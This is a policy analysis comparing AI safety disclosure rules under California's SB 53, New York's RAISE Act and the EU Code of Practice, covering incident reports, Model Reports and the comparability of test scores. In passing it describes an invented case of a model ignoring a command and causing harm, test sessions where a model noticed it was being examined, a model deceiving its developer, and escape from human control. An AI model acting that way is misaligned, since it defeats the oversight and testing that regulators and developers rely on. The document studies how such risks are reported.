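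The Senate analysis reprints a letter in which the bill's sponsors match its provisions to passages in the working group's report. They trace the framework to the report's call for transparency about risks, safeguards and "how the two interrelate", and the summaries in the transparency report to its call for openness about tests before deployment. The sponsors wrote that, instead of setting technical standards, the bill simply required companies "to be transparent about the approaches they are using". They added that the demands were minimal compared with what companies already did voluntarily.

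The sponsors had a reasonable case against fixed standards, since tests for dangerous abilities soon go out of date, but that case doesn't apply to a form. A field reading "Score at which you add safeguards against biological misuse, and the test you use" would let the company choose both the score and the test, and would only require it to report them.

Politics explains some of the rest. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed "simplifying disclosure requirements" among the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The amendments were printed less than a week before the committee's hearing on 11 September 2025, and the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, SB 53 left out some of the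 disclosures required by SB 1047, including those on testing. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that tech industry lobbying had weakened the bill. But industry did not oppose forms as such. CCIA, which opposed SB 53 unless amended, had asked the Commerce Department for a standard questionnaire a year earlier.

The sponsors' letter partly reflects an older draft of the bill. It quotes the working group on the value of publishing safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a model is safe enough, and says this passage was the basis for paragraph (c)(3) of the disclosure section. In the enacted law, that paragraph is the rule about system cards. The four summaries required of large developers cover what a company assessed, found and did, but the law doesn't explicitly require any of them to give the company's reasons for going ahead.

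Lawmakers also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the act covers. The enacted version doesn't let any agency add items to the transparency report. Cal OES can expand the incident form, but adding a field for computing power or a test score to the transparency report would require another bill.

California may later adopt a common safety standard, which SB 53 lacks. In November 2026, Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts he had convened by executive order in September. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the group proposed that the state, not the companies, should set baseline safety standards, that independent testers should check models through training, development and deployment, and that incident reporting should expand. With a common standard, a yes/no field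 such as "Did the model meet the standard?" would mean the same thing for every company.

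## New York's RAISE Act: California's text, a registration form and a regulator that can add fields

New York copied most of its law from California. Both laws require the same basic facts in the transparency report, the same extra summaries from large developers and the same contents in an incident report, so a company can reuse its California answers almost word for word. But New York also has a registration form, and its regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), may be able to change the questions. DIGIT is a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS).

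### "In detail"

Both states require a published framework on the same ten topics. In California, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" each one. The text published by the New York State Senate requires a framework that "describes in detail how the large frontier developer handles" them. "Handles" leaves slightly less room for a developer to describe its intentions instead of its practices, and the Attorney General could cite "in detail" against a company that covers all ten topics in two pages.

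The act does not define "detail", though, and a detailed description can still commit a company to very little. Here are two invented passages on protecting model weights:

> Access to weights follows an internal policy with four tiers, based on the sensitivity of the model, the employee's role and the state of the network. Managers review each request with the security team, weigh the business need and revisit their decisions as circumstances change.

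> No more than 40 employees may hold a copy. Two managers must sign for each one.

The first passage has more detail, but the second is easier to check. If an auditor found 41 employees with copies, the company would have broken its rule.

The version the legislature passed in June 2025 came closer to requiring the second kind of passage. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers had to state the requirements in their safety protocols specifically enough that a reader could easily tell whether the company had followed them. They also had to describe in detail how they tested for misuse, modification by others and escape from human control, and name the senior staff responsible for compliance. The article predicted that these duties would survive the amendments Governor Hochul had negotiated, but the March 2026 text omits the specificity requirement and the duty to name senior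 staff.

Hochul made the amendments a condition of signing the first version, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to technology industry pressure, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails.

Hochul had complained that the first version's duties were too vague. The amendment partly fixed this by naming ten topics that companies must cover, so they no longer have to guess what "reasonable protections" means. But it also removed the requirement that companies be specific in their own protocols, which weakened the standard for what they write about those topics.

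Most companies of this size will presumably be covered by both states' laws and publish one framework for both. If so, New York's "in detail" requirement will also affect how much readers in California learn.

### Two different deadlines

In California, a company can submit its summaries of risks from internal use on a reasonable schedule other than every three months if it tells the state. In New York, it must request the change, and DIGIT must agree. If a company asked to report only in January, DIGIT could ask for something in return, such as summaries that name the models in use.

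DFS guidance makes these summaries due 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to National Law Review. The summary of an assessment finished on 2 January 2027 could reach the state as late as 30 April, nearly four months later. As in California, a company that has made no assessment may have nothing to send.

Incident reports are due much sooner than in California, within 72 hours of the company determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. In the invented laboratory case, where the company learned of the incident on 20 March, the report would be due by 23 March in New York and by 4 April in California. The earlier report would help the state respond but would probably contain less, because three days is a short time to work out why a model ignored a command. Amending the report later is optional in both states.

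The lack of a field for the date of discovery matters even more here than in California because the window is so short, but DIGIT could add one.

### The disclosure statement

No large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the cost of running the scheme. The required contents, as listed in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, are:

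| Item | What the company must give |
|---|---|
| Names | Its identity and every name under which it does business |
| Addresses | Its principal place of business and each office in New York State |
| Owners, if it or its ultimate parent is privately held | Everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, and everyone who did so in the past five years |
| Owners, if it or its ultimate parent is publicly traded | Everyone who beneficially owns 50 per cent or more |
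| Contacts | Names and contact details of a first, second and third contact for official inquiries |

Every item on the registration form is a fixed field or a list of fixed fields. The form is the most structured filing under either state's law, but it does not cover risk or even include the names of the company's models or the computing power used to train them. New York will have an orderly record of who owns the developers, while the developers will still describe in prose what their models might do.

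The ownership lists allow some comparison. If an investment fund holds 6 per cent of one private developer and 9 per cent of another, an official can quickly find its name on both lists. But the lists need not give the size of a holding, so a 6 per cent owner looks the same as a 40 per cent owner.

For publicly traded companies the list will usually be empty, because few have a majority shareholder. A private developer that went public could go from naming eight investors to naming none, even if all eight kept their shares. The act doesn't define "beneficially own". Ownership also differs from control, so a nonprofit that appointed a developer's board but held 2 per cent of the shares would not appear.

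Ownership information could help the state check which companies count as large, because the $500 million revenue threshold includes the revenue of affiliates (companies under common control). But only companies that already consider themselves large will file a statement, so a small laboratory that wrongly ignored its parent's revenue would not be on file.

Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the reported information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. The last trigger is odd because the required items don't include a list of models, so the renewal might not show which model changed hands.

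The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid assessment. A year of daily penalties would total $365,000, well below the $1 million maximum for a first failure to publish a framework.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details, which suggests that the list may name their owners, although the act does not require this. The act's exemption from public records requests covers incident reports and internal-use summaries but does not mention disclosure statements, so a journalist might be able to get the owners' names by requesting those statements.

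New York's public list partly avoids a problem in California, where outsiders cannot tell whether a company that publishes nothing is exempt. A company on the list has accepted that it is a large frontier developer, so a missing framework would be an obvious violation. The list won't show which of a company's models crossed the computing threshold, and smaller frontier developers don't have to register.

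### Could DIGIT require test scores?

Section 1428 lets DIGIT prescribe the form of the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". Read literally, this would allow DIGIT to add any field. Model names and training operations would fit easily. Test scores would fit poorly, because they would go out of date long before the two-year renewal unless every new score counted as a material change and required a new filing. A court might, however, limit the phrase to facts about the company's identity, since that is what the rest of the section covers.

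Section 1429 is a better basis for adding fields. It authorises DIGIT to adopt rules to implement the act, and provides that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it determines that these would help safety and transparency. Its expressly open-ended list of examples includes information after a critical safety incident, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office.

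Suppose DIGIT used this power to require a short form with each transparency report:

> Name of test. Score. Score at which you add safeguards. Date of test.

One argument for the form is that large developers must already summarise the results of their assessments, so it would mostly change how they present information they owe the public anyway. It is also hard to think of a more direct way to get the standardised disclosures the legislature wanted.

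A company that wanted to resist added fields could argue that "may consider" is weaker than "may adopt", a phrase the legislature used elsewhere in the same act. This seems strained, because an agency needs no permission to consider something. The company could also argue that none of the three examples resembles a test score. The system-card rule is a more serious obstacle. Because a system card is enough to comply, DIGIT could not easily insist on a separate form for the same facts. It would have to present the form as an additional requirement, and its power to do that again depends on the meaning of "may consider".

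A rule requiring every company to run the same test would be harder to defend than the form. The act lets each developer assess risk under its own framework, and a compulsory test would change what companies do as well as what they report. The regulator's power to add fields therefore probably covers fields for tests that the company has chosen. Readers could then see each company's threshold and whether its model had crossed it, but they could not rank two companies that had used different tests.

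The act's exemption from records requests would not cover unpublished test scores, so a company that sent them to DIGIT in confidence would have to look elsewhere in state law for protection.

Even with these doubts, New York can do more than California, where adding a field to the transparency report would take another bill. Section 1429 would also support follow-up questions about incidents. In the laboratory case, DIGIT could make a rule requiring the company to explain, say within 60 days, why the model had ignored the command. That explanation would restore some of the detail lost because of the 72-hour deadline.

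### DIGIT before January 2027

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September 2026. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that he is the deputy director responsible for the RAISE Act and works with DFS staff who already specialise in technology regulation, cybersecurity and AI. The portal opened on 10 November. Infobae reports that DIGIT's official page repeats the statutory deadlines and explains that a 24-hour warning to the police about imminent danger does not replace the 72-hour report to the state. Members of the public can also report suspected incidents.

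To register, companies must set up portal access and confirm that the person filing has authority to act for them, according to National Law Review. Neither National Law Review nor Infobae mentions a template for the quarterly summaries, extra fields in the disclosure statement or rules under section 1429. The guidance they describe standardises dates and procedure but leaves the contents of the summaries to the companies.

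No company has yet had to file an incident report or a summary, because the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Summaries for the first full quarter will be due on 30 April 2027. It is less clear whether companies must also report by 30 January on the last quarter of 2026, which ends the day before the law takes effect. DIGIT's first annual report, with anonymised information about incidents and any recommended changes to the act, will follow in 2028, a year after California's.

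On the day the portal opened, Hochul also launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, which will help DIGIT review companies' frameworks and will be one of the few readers with the staff to compare them closely. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that the centre has more than 80 contributing scientists but can study only what companies disclose publicly. The act might give it access to a little more, because DIGIT may pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", and a centre at a state university could arguably be one.

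The proposed RAISE Act 2.0 would add reporting subjects by statute, without relying on section 1429. According to PYMNTS, it would require quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out. It would also give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop their models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). If it passes, DIGIT will have to choose, as with the existing summaries, between accepting whatever the companies write and giving them a form.

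## The EU Code of Practice: a form for model facts and a structured report for systemic risk

The European Union already has a form of the kind that DIGIT might one day write. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, companies record basic facts about a model in a Model Documentation Form and, for the most advanced models, also write a long Model Report on the risks. Independent experts drafted the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Transparency chapter is for all developers of general-purpose models, while the Safety and Security chapter is only for the few whose models carry systemic risk.

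### The Model Documentation Form

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) offers the *Model Documentation Form* as an easy way to compile the information that companies must document. Crosses beside each entry show which of three readers it is for: the AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI in each EU country, or downstream providers, meaning companies that build the model into their own products. Numbers in brackets below are recommended word counts.

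| Group | Fixed fields | Text, lists and links | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names of company and model, release date, EU release date, any earlier model it builds on, proof of authenticity | None | All three, but no proof of authenticity for downstream providers |
| Properties | Input and output types, maximum sizes, number of parameters | Architecture (20), design (100) | All three, but no sizes for national authorities and no design text for downstream providers |
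| Distribution | Type of licence | Sales and access channels, licence link, other assets such as training code | Downstream providers get the licence type and the channels open to them; the authorities get the licence link and the channels in use |
| Use | None | Use policy, intended uses (200), suitable systems (300), integration, hardware and software (100 each) | All three, but the last three items only for downstream providers |
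| Training process | None | Main steps (400), reasons for key choices (200) | AI Office, national authorities |
| Data | Types and sources (tick boxes), number of data points | Collection, scope, processing, checks for unsuitable sources and bias (200 to 400 each) | All three see the tick boxes and the text on processing; the rest is for the authorities |
| Computing power | Training time, number of operations | Method of measurement | AI Office, national authorities |
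| Energy | Megawatt-hours for training, operations for a sample task in use | Methods of measurement | AI Office, national authorities |

The form asks for several numbers in two versions, one precise and one coarse. The AI Office gets the count of training operations to two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25, while a national authority gets only the order of magnitude. The AI Office also sees the number of parameters, while other readers see one of eight ranges, the highest being anything above a trillion. The coarse versions help protect trade secrets. This is hard to do in prose, where a company that wants to be discreet will usually leave the subject out. However, the order of magnitude can be ambiguous near 10^25 operations, the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company that used 9 × 10^24 could record 10^24 or 10^25, depending on whether it drops the leading digit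 or rounds.

Like the state laws, the Form does not settle whether a multiply-and-add step counts as one operation or two, but it requires the company to describe how it counted in a text box beside the number. The box is a temporary measure until the Commission sets a common method in a delegated act, a type of supplementary regulation. If a company counted each step as two operations, a reader can halve its figure to compare it with figures that count each step once.

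Energy is the weakest of the numbers, because a company can enter "N/A" if its computing or hardware supplier has not provided the information needed for an estimate. The company must disclose what kind of information is missing. A developer that rents its machines could therefore enter "N/A" for every model it trains. In October 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the AI Act's objectives on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

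The recommended lengths add up to about 3,000 words, so a completed Form would still be mostly prose. But the prose is divided into short labelled answers, and a twenty-word description of a model's architecture is nearly a fixed field. Answers under the same label are not always comparable. Under "intended uses", a company may describe either the uses it intends or the uses it restricts. If one company lists translation and programming as intended uses and another lists surveillance and gambling as restricted uses, both have answered correctly, but a reader can't tell from the answers how the companies differ.

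The Form has fields for the model's name and the computing power used to train it, the two facts most obviously missing from California's transparency report. It has no field for a safety test, a score or a threshold.

Companies must give downstream providers their entries in the Form without being asked, but the authorities get theirs only after the AI Office has sent a request. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and it can cover only the items strictly necessary for the task. An official who wanted to compare the energy use of ten models would have to justify asking ten companies for that field. The Form is the most carefully designed in any of the four sets of rules, but completed copies could therefore stay in company files most of the time.

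### What a Model Report must contain

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires companies to give the AI Office access to the Model Report by the time they place a model on the market, without waiting for a request. Companies may redact only what national security laws require. Like California's summaries, the report is a narrative on set topics, but its topics are much narrower and many come with instructions on what to include.

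The opening part describes the model's architecture and abilities, how the company trained it, how people use it, and how its versions differ. Most of this can stay "high-level", so the company chooses how much detail to give. The requirements are stricter for the model specification, which explains how the company intends the model to behave. It must list the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. It must also include the system prompt itself, the standing text that a model receives before a user's first message, rather than a description of it.

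The report must then give the company's reasons for going ahead, which California's four summaries may omit. The company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, explain the safety margins it used, and state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail. It must also describe how it reached the decision and whether governments or outside evaluators influenced it.

This part depends on thresholds that the company has already set in its framework. For four specified risks, the framework must define measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. The four are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For the fictional biology test, the reasons might read:

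> We add safeguards when a model scores 70 per cent on our laboratory test. This model scored 62. Further training has raised our earlier models' scores by up to five points, so we act at 65. Our justification no longer holds if a later version scores above 65 or someone finds a better way to draw out this ability.

An official could check the model against that paragraph a year later, but California would accept the sentence "The model did not reach any of our thresholds" in its place.

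The company chooses the size of the margin. The Code sets no minimum, but the margin must be "appropriate" and take account of possible improvements in the model, weaknesses in the tests and failures of the safeguards. The company must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and it may use words instead of numbers. One of the Code's own examples of an estimate is a score of "moderate". The Code's rules on how a company describes its measurements are stricter than its rules on how the company expresses its conclusions.

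### Test results and samples

The Model Report's strictest requirements cover evidence. A company must provide all results of the evaluations that help explain the systemic risks, and describe how it ran each test, which tasks the test included, how it scored the answers, and how it tried to get the model's best performance. If a human baseline exists, the company must compare the scores with it. In the biology example, the 41 per cent that people scored with an ordinary search engine would have to appear beside the 62 per cent.

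The report must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability. Readers can then tell if a low score simply reflects the model's refusal to answer.

With every relevant evaluation, the company must send at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose it drew five of the forty sessions in the biology test. Nine of the forty contained the remark that the questions looked like an exam, so the chance of at least one such session in the sample is about 74 per cent. Somebody at the AI Office would still have to read that session and notice the remark. If the company had noticed it, it would probably have to include those sessions anyway, because the Code also requires particular records that "materially inform the understanding of a systemic risk". The Code therefore comes close to requiring the open narrative of the fictional case,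 which no American rule required.

The section on security resembles a checklist. The Code's appendix lists measures such as encrypting stored model weights, keeping a register of every device that holds a copy, and reviewing who has access at least every six months. A company that departs from the list must justify its alternative. Reports from different companies should therefore at least discuss the same measures, which a general requirement for "appropriate safeguards" would not ensure.

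The same part requires a company to describe, at a high level, how it plans to develop the model over the next six months, whether other AI systems will help, and how future versions may differ. The Commerce Department's notification also covers six months of plans, but the Code has no field for the start date or size of a training run.

### Outside reports, changes and updates

The Code requires evaluation by independent outsiders, with exceptions. The Model Report must include any available reports from these evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, explain why the company chose them, and describe the access and resources they had. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, so a company that gave an outside laboratory nine days would have reason to explain why that was enough.

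A company that used no outside evaluator has to show that it qualified for an exception. It qualifies if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It also qualifies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the company has already judged acceptable.

The part on changes in the risk landscape gives the writer the most freedom. The company must report anything about the model that materially changes the wider risk picture. Examples include a cheaper way to train powerful models and a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. Because this requirement is open-ended, and the Code separately requires companies to look for risks it does not list, reports can cover risks the Code did not anticipate. However, the company still judges what is material.

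The Code sets clearer triggers for updates than California does. A company must revise the Model Report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include new tools for the model, a serious incident or near miss, and better testing methods. For its most capable models, the company must also send a new version at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed. Each update carries a version number, a date and a log of what changed and why.

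If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may release a model and send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead and the changes in the risk landscape. A model released on Monday 1 March 2027 could be in use for three weeks before the AI Office saw a test result.

Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. Any company may also refer to documents it has already sent, or cover several models in one report if it can't explain them separately. These allowances are sensible, but they spread facts across filings, much as California's system-card rule does.

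### Serious incidents

Companies must report nine items about a serious incident. Two are essentially fixed fields: the start and end dates, and the model involved. The rest is text:

- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events;
- the material showing the model's involvement;
- the company's response;
- what it recommends the authorities do;
- an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs;
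- any related patterns that the company has seen since release, such as data on near misses.

The root cause and the related patterns can come in a later report, but the first report must include the other seven items. Its deadline depends on the harm and runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. Until it has resolved the incident, it must send an update at least every four weeks, and its final report is due within 60 days of the resolution.

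In the invented laboratory accident, the company learned on 20 March that the model had caused it. If the technician's burn was serious, the first report would be due by 4 April, the same day as in California. If the technician had died, it would be due by 30 March. If the company finished its corrective work on 15 May, it would have to explain by 14 July, as best it could, why the model did not follow the command. Neither California nor New York requires that follow-up.

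If the company can't fill in an item, it must record that the information is missing, which makes gaps easier to interpret than those in an American report.

The EU list, like the American ones, has no item for the date when the company learned of the model's role, although the deadline for the first report runs from that date. The EU list also centres on harm. A model that deceived its developer without hurting anyone could count as a critical safety incident in California, but under the Code it might be only a near miss, which could require a new version of the Model Report but no incident report.

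On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template with fields that follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's stated aim was consistent and transparent reporting, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, says one would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template lacks one. Such a field would help officials tell apart versions of the same report.

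The Code's preamble provides that filing such a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission has taken the same position. The law firm act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. If it does not, companies may write the root-cause section with their lawyers.

### Signing, or showing compliance another way

The AI Act's duties have applied to newly released general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Signing the Code is an accepted way for a company to show that it complies, but it is not conclusive proof.

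A company that does not sign the Code must find other adequate means of compliance, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are enough. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis that compares the company's measures with the Code's. It also warns that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they comply. A company can sign only some chapters, but it then loses the benefit of the Code for the chapters it leaves out. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

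By September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, plus xAI, which had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. In April it had listed 28 besides xAI. Eight of those, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer listed by September, and AI Studio Delta had been added. None of the eight was a major developer.

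Meta refused to sign the Code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said it created legal uncertainties and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list of signatories either.

The result is less uniform than the documents suggest. The AI Office can ask OpenAI for entries from the Form and will get its Model Reports under the Code's headings. It should get the same kind of Model Report from xAI, but xAI may present the basic facts in its own way. Meta may choose its own format for both. The transparency chapter ties the Form to annexes of the AI Act that also bind non-signatories, so those companies must still document much the same subjects, but they don't have to use the Form's ranges, units or two significant figures. A gap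 analysis would make reporting somewhat more uniform, because it would at least follow the Code's list of measures.

### Drafts and later guidance

The drafters seem to have moved away from numerical measures. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) introduced the Model Documentation Form so that companies could record information about their models in one place. The draft left out key performance indicators, which measure how well a company meets a commitment, and the chairs said not to expect any in the final text. According to the draft's overview, they sharpened the reporting commitments instead.

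That choice helps explain why the final Code requires companies to describe their evaluations in great detail but sets no common standard of success. The draft had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The number of commitments is a poor guide to the level of detail, since the one on Model Reports alone contains seven measures.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the draft's safety measures with what leading companies had already adopted or promised voluntarily. This is a natural way to judge how much extra work the Code creates. It would not settle Meta's complaint that the Code goes far beyond the law, because a measure can be common practice without the AI Act requiring it.

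Since then, guidance has come through several channels, including a signatory taskforce chaired by the AI Office. Its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, dealt partly with "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company considers going further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. The AI Office emphasised that companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A company could easily justify going ahead in its Model Report by writing that a rival's model is no safer, but the AI Office evidently does not want companies to use that argument often.

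The guidance closest to a form covers who is responsible for risk inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, includes a detailed checklist and interprets the commitment to divide responsibility among people who oversee, own, monitor and provide assurance about risk. The Code presumes that a company has met this commitment if, among other things, a specific committee oversees risk and an executive who does not run research or product development monitors it. Each condition could be a yes/no field, but a company's framework only has to describe the arrangement.

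The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Signatories would then have to decide whether to sign the new text. If only some did, companies might report under different versions.

### What the public can read

Companies must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove commercially sensitive material or anything that would weaken their safeguards. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk results and the safeguards. Companies do not have to publish the scores, the five samples or the safety margin, which can stay with the AI Office under its legal duty of confidentiality. They also do not have to publish summaries for models that qualify as similarly safe or safer.

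The Code allows a company to publish more than it requires, and even to deliver its Model Report through a public link. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 31 July 2026) describes OpenAI's account of how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code. Such an account is an open narrative about the company and doesn't replace the report on a particular model.

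The AI Act also requires a public summary of the data used to train a model, separate from the Form. In late August 2026 the AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office also questioned some developers about safety, but the Commission has not officially named them.

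Outsiders will therefore often learn more from the American disclosures, even though the EU collects far more information. New York and California require large developers to publish their frameworks and risk summaries for each new frontier model, whether or not publication is necessary to reduce a risk. Developers may redact some of this material.

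## Comparing developers, models and years

Comparing two developers requires the same fact from both, in the same form. The table shows how each set of rules covers seven such facts. "Topic only" means the Commerce Department's proposal listed the subject but left the format to the bureau's follow-up questions.

| Fact | Commerce proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Not in the text | Not at all | Not at all | Fixed field |
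| Dangerous-capability score | Topic only | Set-topic narrative, number optional | Set-topic narrative, number optional | Set-topic narrative, all relevant results |
| Threshold reached | Not in the text | Set-topic narrative, if the company mentions it | Set-topic narrative, if the company mentions it | Set-topic narrative, against measurable tiers |
| Outside testing | Not in the text | Set-topic narrative | Set-topic narrative | Set-topic narrative, with the testers' reports |
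| Safeguards | Topic only | Set-topic narrative | Set-topic narrative | Set-topic narrative, partly against a checklist |
| Incident date | Not at all | Fixed field | Fixed field | Fixed field |
| Ownership | Topic only, for model weights | Not at all | Fixed field | Not at all |

Under all three later sets of rules, developers report safety facts in prose. They submit the fixed fields in the table mainly to regulators, so outsiders will see few of the answers.

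### Two scores on one biology test

Suppose a regulator added a field for the dangerous-capability score. Two invented developers run the same written biology test, this time with their models answering the questions, and fill in the field:

> Developer A: 62 per cent. Developer B: 48 per cent.

Developer A let its model search the web and run code, gave it ten attempts at each question, and counted a question as correct if any attempt succeeded. Developer B allowed one attempt and no tools. A's model looks more dangerous than B's, but these differences in testing could account for that.

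The ten attempts alone could explain the gap. Suppose the test has 100 questions, and A's model always gets 30 of them right but has only a 6 per cent chance on each attempt at the other 70. With one attempt, it would score about 34 (30 + 70 × 0.06). With ten attempts, its chance of getting each of the harder questions right at least once rises to 46 per cent (1 − 0.94^10), so it would score about 62 (30 + 70 × 0.46). With one attempt, A's model would therefore be 14 points behind B's instead of 14 ahead, even with its tools.

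A reader can't correct for this with a standard deduction, because the effect varies by model. If A's model gave the same answer every time, its score on one attempt would also be 62. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found the same problem in real tests, which changed the software around several models so that it split each task into pieces and combined the partial answers. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the share of safe answers fell by one point for one model and by 38 for another.

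With more fields, the two entries might look like this:

| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Test, version and number of questions | Same test, 100 questions | Same test, 100 questions |
| Model version | Before refusal training | Before refusal training |
| Tools | Web search, code | None |
| Attempts per question | 10 | 1 |
| How attempts count | Any correct answer | Single answer |
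| Score as first reported | 62% | 48% |
| Score with no tools, one attempt | 29% | 48% |
| Score with tools, ten attempts | 62% | 81% |

The fields for tools and attempts show only that the reported scores aren't comparable. The last two rows make them comparable, but this takes more work because each company has to rerun the test under the other's conditions. The row without tools shows what the models know. An attacker would use tools and keep trying, so the bottom row is closer to the real danger, which B's original 48 badly understated. With only 100 questions, luck can easily move a score by five points.

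METR asked the Commerce Department for several of these conditions in 2024, and researchers have since proposed reporting standards for single evaluations. Developers seldom supply the details unprompted. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations for *Evaluation Cards*, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5 per cent of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on the same model, the outsiders supplied 16.6 per cent of the fields and the developers none.

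In the same collection, 98.2 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent threshold in about half of cases. These were presumably popular models on popular tests, where agreement should be easiest.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) tried to compare ten models on seven measures of ability, safety and openness, but had to estimate 13 of the 70 entries. The paper warns that putting scores on one scale does not make the underlying tests equivalent.

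### Scoring the documents

Other researchers score what companies disclose instead of what their models can do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators include whether a company discloses the computing power used in its final training run and whether it discloses its risk thresholds. The team invited 23 companies to report against the indicators. Seven did, and the team compiled reports on six others from public documents.

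Two people independently scored each of the 1,300 entries and agreed on 89.4 per cent of them. Readers can therefore turn prose into something close to fixed fields if the questions are narrow enough, but the project took the team a year. The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

A high score on this index means that a company disclosed a lot, which doesn't make its model safe. Scores also partly reflect effort, since the researchers let companies respond to their first scores and the replies raised the average by nearly ten points. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers cannot rule out that a model had seen the questions in training.

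The average had been 58 in 2024, but the steep fall since then may partly reflect changes to the index, most of which the researchers rewrote in between. Only nine indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the remaining 36 were modified, split or merged from older ones. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, and it is hard to tell how much of that came from changes in Meta's disclosure and how much from changes in the indicators. Comparing a single field across years is more reliable. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training operations and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

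Scores for frontier AI frameworks depend even more on the scorer. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave twelve companies between 8 per cent (Cohere) and 34 per cent (Anthropic), with a median of 18. The researchers scored each of the 65 criteria at one of seven values from 0 to 100. If all criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25 to 50 would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes could bring OpenAI (33) level with Anthropic, or put Google DeepMind (20) ahead of Meta (21).

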